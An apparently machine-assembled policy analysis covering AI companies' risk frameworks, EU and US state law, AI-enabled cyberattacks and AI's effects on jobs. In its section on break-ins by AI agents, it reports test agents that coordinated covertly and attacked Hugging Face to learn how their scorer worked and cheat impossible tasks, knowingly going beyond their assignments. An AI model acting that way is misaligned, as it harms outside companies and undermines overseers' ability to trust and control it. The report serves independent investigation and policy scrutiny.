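Social harms usually don't get that intermediate status. Silva and Oduro point out that most frameworks have no threshold that would oblige a company to act if its model systematically disadvantaged Black users in housing, employment or criminal justice. A company may still test for such bias, but its framework doesn't require any safeguard if the result is bad.

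Difficulty of measurement can't be the whole explanation, because company policies include some risks that are measured badly. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that can automate research, but it has revised the definition twice since February 2026 and admits that the threshold is hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that judging its newest model to be below an earlier version of the threshold required more subjective judgements than it would like. It kept the threshold because it considers the danger grave, since AI that speeds up AI research could bring on all the other threats very quickly. A company that was equally worried about concentrated power could accept a rough measure of that too.

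### What five companies cover

The table below compares five companies' frameworks. It draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). The entry for Meta is based on Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which describes Meta's framework as of November 2025.

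OpenAI has two entries because its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the basis of its approach to the most serious risks.

| Framework | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
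| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical, biological | No threshold | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exploratory |
| Meta, November 2025 | Chemical, biological | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness*, April 2025 | Chemical, biological; others under research | Yes | Under research | Yes | Removed |
| OpenAI, *Governance*, May 2026 | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Part of loss of control | Named, but no risk levels |
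| xAI, June 2026 | CBRN | Yes | Yes | No separate category | Yes |

None of these lists has a category for unemployment, discrimination or a small group seizing power. Anthropic's comes closest to covering a seizure of power, because its threshold for automated research concerns fields where rapid progress could upset the global balance of power, such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research.

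A company may address a risk even where the table shows a gap. Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities even though its policy has no threshold for them, and it deals with California's legal definitions in a separate document. It reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society.

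### How the lists changed

OpenAI used to track persuasion alongside weapons, cyberattack and autonomous AI. It removed the category in April 2025, arguing that many of the problems need solutions across society and that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes OpenAI's plan to handle the risk by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that some specialists welcomed the revised framework's clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were concerned.

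One of OpenAI's reasons concerns whether persuasion can cause severe harm, while the other, that the risk needs solutions across society, concerns who can reduce it. Even if governments and broadcasters have to do most to reduce it, OpenAI can still limit what its own models do, as its restrictions on campaigning show.

Five months later Google DeepMind did the opposite. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which a model would reach if someone could misuse it to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company had developed new tests with human participants. Both companies faced much the same scientific difficulties, so their opposite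 decisions suggest that a company's priorities affect what it tries to measure.

Google DeepMind calls its new manipulation threshold exploratory and doesn't recommend very costly security for models that reach it, because manipulation would cause harm more slowly than other misuse and society could defend itself in other ways.

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents in 2026 because European rules name it. In its *Governance Framework*, OpenAI sets three levels of risk each for cyberattack, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. That is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on who runs them and how many people they reach. But it also means no test result obliges OpenAI to add safeguards against manipulation before release.

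xAI changed its list in a similar way. At the end of 2025, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote to comply with California's law, had two broad categories: malicious use and loss of control. By June 2026 the company had adopted the European categories, including manipulation.

Two other companies go further. Silva and Oduro report that NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee. Cohere's covers harm in ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. Companies can therefore include social harms in their frameworks and attach procedures to them, but a longer list of harms doesn't necessarily make a framework better. When Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against risk-management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, Cohere's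 scored lowest, at 8%, and Anthropic's highest, at 34%.

### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale dangers it calls systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act.

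Companies that follow this chapter must always assess four risks:

- CBRN attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections

Under the European rules, companies must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include threats to economic security, democratic processes and non-discrimination, as well as concentration of power. The rules thus cover the risks that the companies' lists leave out, but each company decides whether its model poses them on a scale that requires a full assessment.

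It is also unclear what a good assessment of these wider risks would look like. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note that the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts don't agree on what those methods are. Their research agenda covers cyberattack, CBRN weapons and some forms of loss of control. It leaves out algorithmic bias and the loss of jobs to AI, although they think some of the same questions arise there. A company that wanted to assess the risk of mass unemployment properly would have much less research to build on.

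### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework.

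The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
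- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out harm from information that is already publicly available in a similar form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to follow California's law.

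The legal thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's. An accident that killed 60 people could count as catastrophic in California but would fall well short of the *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The laws and company policies cover much the same kinds of danger, however, partly because legislators borrowed from companies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. The companies then revised their documents to comply with those laws. Because the lists were not drawn up independently, their agreement is weak evidence that these are the worst risks.

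### Government institutes

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in 2023 and renamed them in 2025. That February, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

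In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center also examines foreign AI systems for hidden vulnerabilities and malign influence, and defends American companies against what the department considers burdensome foreign regulation.

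These remits set priorities more than strict limits. Researchers at the British institute have continued to study political persuasion, and its Alignment Project funds work on loss of control. But neither institute regulates AI companies, and neither announcement made an institute responsible for unemployment or government abuse of power.

### Three test cases

Three invented cases illustrate the differences. In the first, criminals use AI to shut down hospital computers in several cities on one day, and 200 patients die. In the second, employers replace five million office workers over several years. In the third, a national leader uses AI to monitor opponents and replace disloyal officials, then cancels elections without killing anyone.

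| Rule or body | Cyberattack | Unemployment | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Most have a cyber threshold | No category | No category |
| EU code | Companies must assess it | Only if a company identifies it as a systemic risk | Only if a company identifies it, or it involves one of the four named risks |
| California and New York laws | Depends on human oversight | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
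| British institute | Within its focus | Outside its announced focus | Outside its announced focus |
| US center | Within its focus | Outside its announced focus | Outside its announced focus |

The cyberattack is the easiest case, but California's definition still has a gap. The attack clearly qualifies if the criminals give an AI system a goal and leave it to choose its targets and break in. If a skilled hacker supervises every step, the clause on cyberattacks doesn't apply, even if just as many patients die. The EU code has no condition about human supervision. This difference may not affect testing much, since a company will probably look for the same hacking skills in both cases, but it does affect which risks California requires the company to manage.

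Mass unemployment could cause large enough losses to qualify, but it doesn't meet the other criteria. If each of the five million workers had earned $60,000 a year, they would lose $300 billion in annual pay, which is within the range that OpenAI calls severe. However, the losses don't come from a single incident, wages aren't damaged property, and hiring fewer people isn't a crime. The harm also doesn't meet OpenAI's requirement that it be immediate or impossible to remedy, because governments could respond with benefits, retraining or new taxes.

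The state laws don't cover a leader using AI to seize power, because the AI does what its user wants. Even if the leader's forces killed hundreds of protesters, the model would not have escaped control, and a human would have supervised the violence. California's law also excludes lawful federal activity, and a leader who controls the legislature and the courts can make many of their own actions lawful. The EU code lists concentration of power among its examples, but the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

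### The case for short lists

The best argument for a short list of risks is that it can be enforced. A developer can stop its model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, and an inspector can check whether the company ran its weapons tests and installed the safeguards it had promised. It would be much harder to decide whether a company had broken a duty to prevent unemployment, because jobs also depend on its customers' hiring decisions, interest rates and trade.

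Rules made in advance are also especially important for sudden and irreversible disasters. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, which may be impossible if the first accident is a pandemic. Legislators have time to observe slower harms and respond, and other laws already cover many of these harms. An employer that uses a biased hiring system can face a discrimination claim, and competition authorities can investigate a company that abuses its dominance.

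These arguments are weakened because the short lists are less precise than their defenders suggest. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". Commitments can also depend on competitors. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but it must announce the change, keep its own protections stronger than that developer's, and judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. An outsider would often struggle to prove that a company had broken such a promise.

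Relying on other laws works better for some harms than for others. Discrimination law gives an injured person someone to sue, but nobody is legally responsible for the combined effect of thousands of lawful decisions to replace workers. The courts that ought to stop a seizure of power may be among its first targets. Most companies also scored near zero on procedures for discovering risks they hadn't already listed, so a new danger could go unnoticed even if a company enforces its framework well.

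Short lists of risks also influence research. Silva and Oduro argue that frameworks determine which tests people build, and that those tests affect which research gets funded and published. If so, a risk that companies leave out today because nobody can measure it will probably remain hard to measure.

For power concentration, the useful measure may be a control on people inside the company rather than a test of the model. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, all developers should prevent even their chief executives from getting around the rules on internal use. An auditor could check this by inspecting permissions and logs, without estimating the chance of a coup. But Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting its industry-wide recommendations on its own. Google DeepMind considers its existing background checks and access restrictions sufficient against insiders who might misuse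 its models for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation.

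## Is AI-enabled cyberattack still neglected?

AI-enabled cyberattack as a whole is no longer neglected, though some parts of it may be. Most company frameworks, the EU code and the state laws cover it in some form, and the Delphi panel rated it among the most severe risks. In 2026, AI companies and some governments also put much more money into defending against it.

People can use AI to break into computers, and AI agents can also do so without being told to. A hospital defends itself against both kinds of attack in much the same way. A company can try to prevent the second kind by changing how it trains and contains its own agents, but it has no such control over a criminal using somebody else's model.

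### Attacks by people using AI

Many of the attacks that officials warned about in 2026 involved tools that began as aids for security testing. These tools use AI agents to look for weaknesses in a network, and some are free to download. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance on defending against them. It had recorded a marked rise in such attacks since September, and according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, they led to break-ins and disrupted organisations' work. The attackers relied on weaknesses such as leaked passwords and badly configured systems, not new flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

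American agencies issued similar warnings. On 13 November the FBI reported that one such tool let people with little technical skill attack many organisations at once, as The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes. On 30 November the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks and essential services, said it had responded to numerous incidents but gave no number, as MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes. On 5 December the FBI warned the public about campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement that had been running since at least October. According to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*, officials suspect hackers affiliated with China of several recent breaches, including one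 of an unclassified CIA system, but China rejects the accusation.

The clearest numbers come from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data within days of discovering them. The regulator received 303 reports in September, about 10 a day, and 830 in the first 16 days of October, about 52 a day, according to Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*. *Double Trouble*, an article on the same figures, links many of the breaches to AI tools but doesn't count them. It also notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies, so a few large attacks may account for many of the reports. Nobody has measured how much of the surge AI caused.

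British counts are harder to interpret. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC handled 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to 31 August 2026. But The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, gave a figure of four a week earlier in the year, which would be about 200 a year. Neither figure covers the rise since September.

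### Break-ins by AI agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents that should have been working separately found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents took part, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They did so despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

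Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their remit excluded a later breach of OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans for preventing another attack.

This left important work undone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has proposed that outside researchers investigate whether particular training caused such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months. The usual methods of estimating cyber risk offer little help because they assume human attackers whose behaviour is fairly stable, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

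OpenAI has good reasons to stop its agents from attacking other companies, but less reason to let outsiders publish an account of how its training went wrong. METR admits that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some decisions about the published account. A larger grant to METR wouldn't remove that pressure, but a legal right of access might. Independent investigation of these incidents therefore looks neglected, more for lack of access than lack of money.

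### The money and tools for defence

The largest new commitment came from OpenAI, which promised $1 billion on 3 September to help water and electricity companies, local governments, small banks, non-profits and open-source projects use its cyber models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports that the money is credit for OpenAI's products, which the company wants defenders to use within six months. The credit's face value is more than half of what Manifund expects its 13 AI safety funders to give in 2026. A water company can use the credit to search old code for flaws, but not to hire a technician or replace a pump controller.

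OpenAI's $1bn pledge followed an open letter of 27 August in which more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, warned of a "narrowing window" for defenders. OpenAI argues that the benefits must reach beyond the largest companies and best-equipped security teams (*OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The company also stands to gain customers when the credit runs out.

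The OpenAI Foundation has a separate programme, which Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* presents as the foundation's next major area of work after medicine and jobs. Cyber-resilience is one of the programme's four priorities, but the foundation had still not published the grants in November, so outsiders could not tell how much of the money would go to it. Manifund lists only three publicly named staff for the whole programme, including a head of bio-resilience but no equivalent for cyber.

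Governments have responded differently. Britain announced a £90 million package and is planning Cyber Shield, a national system of AI-assisted defence. Japan promised emergency measures after the October breaches. In the United States, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA had lost funding and influence by May, and that former officials doubted it could still help utilities and banks prepare. CISA still publishes advice and responds to attacks, but local organisations that relied on it for practical help may have no other source of it.

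AI has also made it much easier to find flaws before attackers do. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, after finding 22 in an earlier version with an older model. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security* quotes Mozilla's technology chief as saying that defenders finally have a chance to win decisively. His optimism seems more justified for Firefox than for software whose owners can't fix flaws as quickly. The Record reports that the NCSC has warned of a "patch wave", in which AI uncovers vulnerabilities faster than most organisations can fix them.

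AI systems can also write mathematical proofs that a program is free of certain flaws, and a computer can check every step. Such a proof rules out those flaws under the conditions it covers, while a search that finds no flaws may have missed some. But a proof can't help if someone leaks an administrator's password. The OpenAI Foundation advertised for a director of formal methods, the field that produces these proofs, but Manifund found that the advertisement was gone by November.

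### Whether ordinary security is still enough

The agencies' advice is mostly familiar: install updates, take unnecessary systems off the internet, limit what each account can do, and require more than a password to log in. They have evidence that this advice addresses the main weaknesses. In the NCSC's annual figures, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four well-known ways, including phishing and misuse of valid accounts. CISA found that the new AI tools don't change which techniques attackers use or which weaknesses they target.

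Still, attacks that use familiar routes can be hard to prevent. Attackers can enter through a public website using a flaw its owner had no way of knowing about, and even careful employees sometimes fall for a fraudulent email.

Specialists who fear that attackers will overwhelm defenders put more weight on speed. The security company Elastic found that intruders used stolen login details an average of eight minutes after the first infection. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of Nextron Systems says that an alert may arrive within seconds while deciding to shut down an important system takes an hour. Defenders can't simply automate that decision because, as Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, they have to worry about breaking things. If an AI agent crashes a hospital's computers, a patient may die, but a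 criminal who caused the crash loses little.

An invented example shows how both views can be right. Suppose a clinic faces 100 serious attempts a year and 2% succeed, so it suffers two break-ins. Ordinary precautions that stop 90% of these would reduce the number to 0.2, or one every five years. If AI lets attackers make ten times as many attempts, an unprotected clinic suffers 20 break-ins a year and a protected one suffers two, as many as an unprotected clinic did before. The precautions still stop 90% of break-ins, and they are more valuable because they now prevent 18 a year instead of 1.8.

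The real increase for a well-run clinic would probably be smaller. An agent gains nothing by retrying a weakness that has been repaired, and speed matters most when a defence depends on someone reacting. An attacker can't get into a disconnected machine over the internet, however fast or long they try. This is why Roth recommends removing every connection, account and feature that an organisation doesn't need. The current tools are also noisy, so decoys and monitoring can expose them, though attackers may learn to make them quieter.

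The success of a cyberattack can depend heavily on the defender. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two tests in which CISA staff posed as attackers at infrastructure operators that had asked for an assessment. At one operator they spread through the network without the security team noticing, but at the other the team caught and isolated their first attempt. Two volunteers are too few to show how common either result is, but the results suggest that organisations of this kind can defend themselves better. That makes helping the weaker ones more promising than if attackers always won.

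### Large companies and small organisations

Large companies have strong commercial reasons to protect themselves. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover had more than $260 million in direct losses from a 2025 attack, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. Large firms also get new defences early. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a handful of big software companies, and OpenAI's cyber service had 2,000 organisations and workspaces using it by September, including security companies and defence organisations. A donor who paid to protect large companies further would mostly replace money they would have spent anyway.

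Companies have little reason to spend their own money preventing other people's losses. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover, for example, also hurt its suppliers and the British economy. Regulation can address this problem more directly than grants can. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had not become law by May 2026, when the government carried it over to the next session of Parliament, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026).

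Small organisations lose less in each attack, but there are many of them. They once had some protection because skilled attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets. Roth argues that cheap AI agents have removed that protection, since an attacker can now afford to examine a small firm's website as closely as a bank's. The NCSC foresaw this problem in 2025, when it predicted a growing divide between organisations that kept up with AI-enabled threats and those that did not (ITPro, *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*).

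Practical help with computer security is neglected for small organisations, although free advice is plentiful and much of what one agency publishes repeats another's. A shop without a computer specialist would gain more from someone who could spend a day fixing its systems, or from software with safe settings switched on from the start, than from another guide. A supplier that required a second login step for all its customers could protect thousands of shops at once. But suppliers seldom pay for their customers' losses, and customers may complain about the inconvenience.

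### Volunteer-run software

Companies and governments depend on open-source software, some of it maintained by volunteers in their spare time. One flaw can expose a huge number of users. In October 2026, researchers used AI to help find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites rely on. In theory, an intruder could have used them to take control of a web server without a password, and governments and companies hurried to install fixes.

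Open-source maintainers can apply for OpenAI's credit, which may help them develop fixes as well as find flaws. Finding flaws without fixing them could leave maintainers worse off. A volunteer with two free evenings a week can't work through 271 vulnerabilities as a paid team can, and anyone else with a capable model could exploit the flaws that remain. Paying maintainers would directly address this shortage of time. So would funding proofs for the most widely used components, because everyone who installed the proven version would benefit.

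The gap exists because each user would gain from safer software but can leave someone else to pay for it. A few famous projects have rich sponsors, so a donor would do best to look for components that many systems depend on and few people maintain. There is a strong case that this area is neglected, because the harm could spread widely and the missing work is easy to identify.

### Hospitals, utilities and local government

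An attack on a hospital or water system can kill people as well as cost money. Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, struck 14 of the 16 American critical infrastructure sectors in 2025, according to The Record. Most of those attacks could have been carried out without AI. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC expects attackers to use AI against old technology throughout Britain's essential services by 2028. The forecast doesn't include an estimate of deaths.

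Water utilities and other public bodies now get a great deal of attention. After attacks on American water systems in 2026, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credit and assistance. Teams found and repaired flaws while the water kept running. OpenAI then committed $1 billion and began a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of public bodies. Utilities serving more than half of the US population attended an OpenAI meeting in September, but attendance doesn't show that their systems are any safer.

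Staff and equipment for poorer operators are harder to donate, and remain neglected even after the billion-dollar offer. Some control equipment is too old to update, and a hospital can't close for a week while engineers replace its network. One specialist quoted by Cybersecurity Dive describes state and local governments as among the country's most targeted and least resourced organisations. In *FBI working with private sector and US allies*, Combs (2026) reports an FBI official's advice to keep certain infrastructure devices offline. This costs little where a device doesn't need a connection, but if operators use the connection to run a remote pumping station, somebody has to pay for staff to go there instead.

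### Misuse of open models

Leading American companies restrict access to their most capable cyber models, but people can download open models and run them without supervision. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes fears that rapid improvements in these models will bring serious attacks sooner than officials had expected. The FBI found that the attack tools it examined most often used cheap Chinese models. Open models increase the number of people who can attack, which makes every other part of the problem worse.

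It's much less clear what more work would achieve. The developer of one widely abused tool took down the original in October, but copies and a commercial version continued to spread. A ban on such tools would also hurt defenders, because honest testers use the same kinds of tools to find weaknesses. Developers could test open models for dangerous skills before release, since they can't recall the models afterwards. Many attackers also reach models through online services, sometimes with stolen accounts, which the companies running those services could look for and close. A developer in one country has little reason to take these steps to protect victims in another, which explains the gap but also makes the problem hard to solve. The evidence supports paying for trials of these measures before any large programme.

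### Where more effort would help most

The strongest cases for more effort are repairs to volunteer-run software, practical help for small and poorly funded organisations, and independent investigation of break-ins by AI agents. Large companies need regulation more than donations. Some of the money could come from within cyber defence. If OpenAI gave 5% of its $1 billion as cash instead of credit, it could pay 500 technicians $100,000 each for a year. Cash would cost the company more, because it can probably provide a dollar's worth of its own service for less than a dollar. But a small utility with known flaws and nobody to fix them would benefit more from a technician than from credit.

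## Do the economic dangers of AI get less attention than they warrant?

The leading AI companies' safety frameworks leave out unemployment and inequality. That alone doesn't mean economic harm is neglected, because ministries, central banks and trade unions were dealing with lost jobs long before AI. The answer differs for three dangers that people often treat as one.

One danger is a painful transition, in which workers lose jobs faster than they can find new ones. An insurance clerk might spend a year out of work and then take a job at lower pay. Another is lasting inequality, as income shifts from labour (wages and benefits) to capital (profits, rent and interest). This could happen even if everyone had a job, with pay stagnating while the owners of AI companies and data centres grew rich. The last is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces the labour and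 consent that institutions depend on. This could happen even if everyone had a comfortable income.

A remedy for one danger may do nothing for another. Insurance against lost wages would help the clerk, but it wouldn't change who owns the data centres. A large monthly payment from the state could end poverty while making people more dependent on whoever controls the state.

### Who works on them

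Economists routinely study jobs and inequality, and many now study AI too. In 2022 the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, surveyed about 2,000 employers and 5,000 workers in seven countries on AI. In 2026 it surveyed more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries.

The OpenAI Foundation's separate economic programme, announced in May 2026, starts with $250 million. Siddarth and Zaremba write in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* that it will fund better measurement, help for workers during the transition, and new ways to share the gains from AI, but they don't say how much each will get or over what period. The sum is about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026 alone. Some of the taxes on AI profits that the foundation proposes to study would reduce the value of its own stake in OpenAI.

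Far fewer people work on gradual disempowerment. Six researchers, most of them in AI or AI safety, set out the idea at length in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Follow-up papers include *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026).

| Who | Work | Danger covered |
|---|---|---|
| University and bank economists | Estimates of AI's effects on jobs, pay and profits | Transition, inequality |
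| Labour ministries and statistics offices | Unemployment insurance, help with job searches, employment data | Mainly transition |
| OECD | Surveys and forecasts | Mainly transition |
| OpenAI Foundation | Grants for measurement, support and sharing gains | Transition, inequality, some of disempowerment |
| Epoch AI | New programmes on the economics of AI | Depends on the projects it chooses |
| Kulveit and colleagues, and a few others | Theory and proposed measures | Disempowerment |

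### What the job figures show

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). If AI had already put many millions of Americans out of work permanently, the rate would probably be much higher. But the rate counts people as unemployed only if they are available for work and looking for it. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reports that the labour force shrank by about 1.04 million over the year. If all those people had stayed in the labour force and not found work, unemployment would have been about 4.6%.

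Most of them probably weren't discouraged by AI. Economists point to retirements and tighter immigration, and the number of people outside the labour force who want a job fell by 547,000 in November. The national rate can still hide a bad market for one group. There were slightly more vacancies than unemployed people, yet young Americans found it very hard to get hired.

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 American layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count could be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Workplace Insight's *Evidence of AI-driven job losses remains limited, says Oxford Economics report* describes the suspicion that blaming AI sounds better to investors than blaming weak demand or earlier over-hiring. The count could also be too low. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000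 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) points out that it omits hiring freezes and jobs that companies leave empty when someone resigns.

The number of announced job cuts attributed to AI also varies widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counted 38,579 in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. The work that AI can do can't have changed that much in a month, so the figures partly reflect what companies announce and the reasons they choose to give.

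Estimates of AI's net effect on employment try to include jobs that are never advertised. *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports the bank's estimate from earlier in the year that AI was replacing about 25,000 jobs a month and helping to create 9,000. The net loss of 16,000 a month is about 0.1% of the labour force over a year. Building data centres has raised construction employment by 319,000 above its trend since 2022, but many of these jobs will end when the building work does. Fortune (2026) cites a forecast that the boom will create 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and about 697,000 permanent ones.

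Surveys of employers disagree about whether AI increases or reduces employment. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that in the OECD survey, 11% of firms using AI had reduced their staff in the past year, compared with 12% of firms not using it. Another 39% of the AI users had added staff. These figures don't show that AI creates jobs, because growing firms may be readier to buy new tools, and a firm that uses AI well may take customers from one that doesn't, causing job losses there. De Lima, Johnston and Malin (2026), in *AI impact on employment 2026*, asked firms how AI itself had affected their staffing. The share reporting that it had cut their workforce was five percentage points higher than the share reporting an increase. Their survey counts firms, so a company that cut three jobs weighs as much as one that cut 3,000.

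The evidence of harm is most consistent for inexperienced workers. Among the AI-using firms the OECD surveyed, a third of those that had cut staff said AI played some role. Of these, 47% said inexperienced employees had suffered more, while 9% said experienced employees had. Goldman Sachs found that the gap in unemployment between entry-level and experienced workers had widened by 0.6 percentage points since before the pandemic.

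People who lose jobs to AI may also take longer to find new ones. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after AI-related layoffs* describes a study of more than 15,000 workers who lost their jobs between 2016 and 2025. Nobody had asked them whether AI was the reason, so the bank scored each case by the worker's occupation, the industry's use of AI and whether the employer had abolished the position. From 2025, workers with the top 30% of scores searched for work about a month longer than others and were about ten percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Before 2023, the two groups hardly differed. AI plausibly caused the change, though software firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic could account for some of it.

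### A slow start and a possible rush

AI's small economic effects so far are weak evidence about its later effects, because most people barely use it at work. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) reports an OECD survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries in which fewer than 10% used AI daily for their jobs. However, confident predictions of larger effects have already proved wrong. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pledges $250 Million to Help AI-Disrupted Workers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in May that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then.

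Goldman Sachs now expects AI to displace about 15 million American workers, or 9%, over ten years. Displacement means leaving a job, and many of these people would find another. IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026) describes the bank's concern that a recession would speed up displacement, as firms short of customers look to cut costs.

Timing could matter as much as the total. If the 15 million moves were spread evenly and each person searched for work for six months, AI would add about 0.4 percentage points to the unemployment rate. If a recession concentrated ten million of the moves in two years and each search took a year, AI would add nearly three points.

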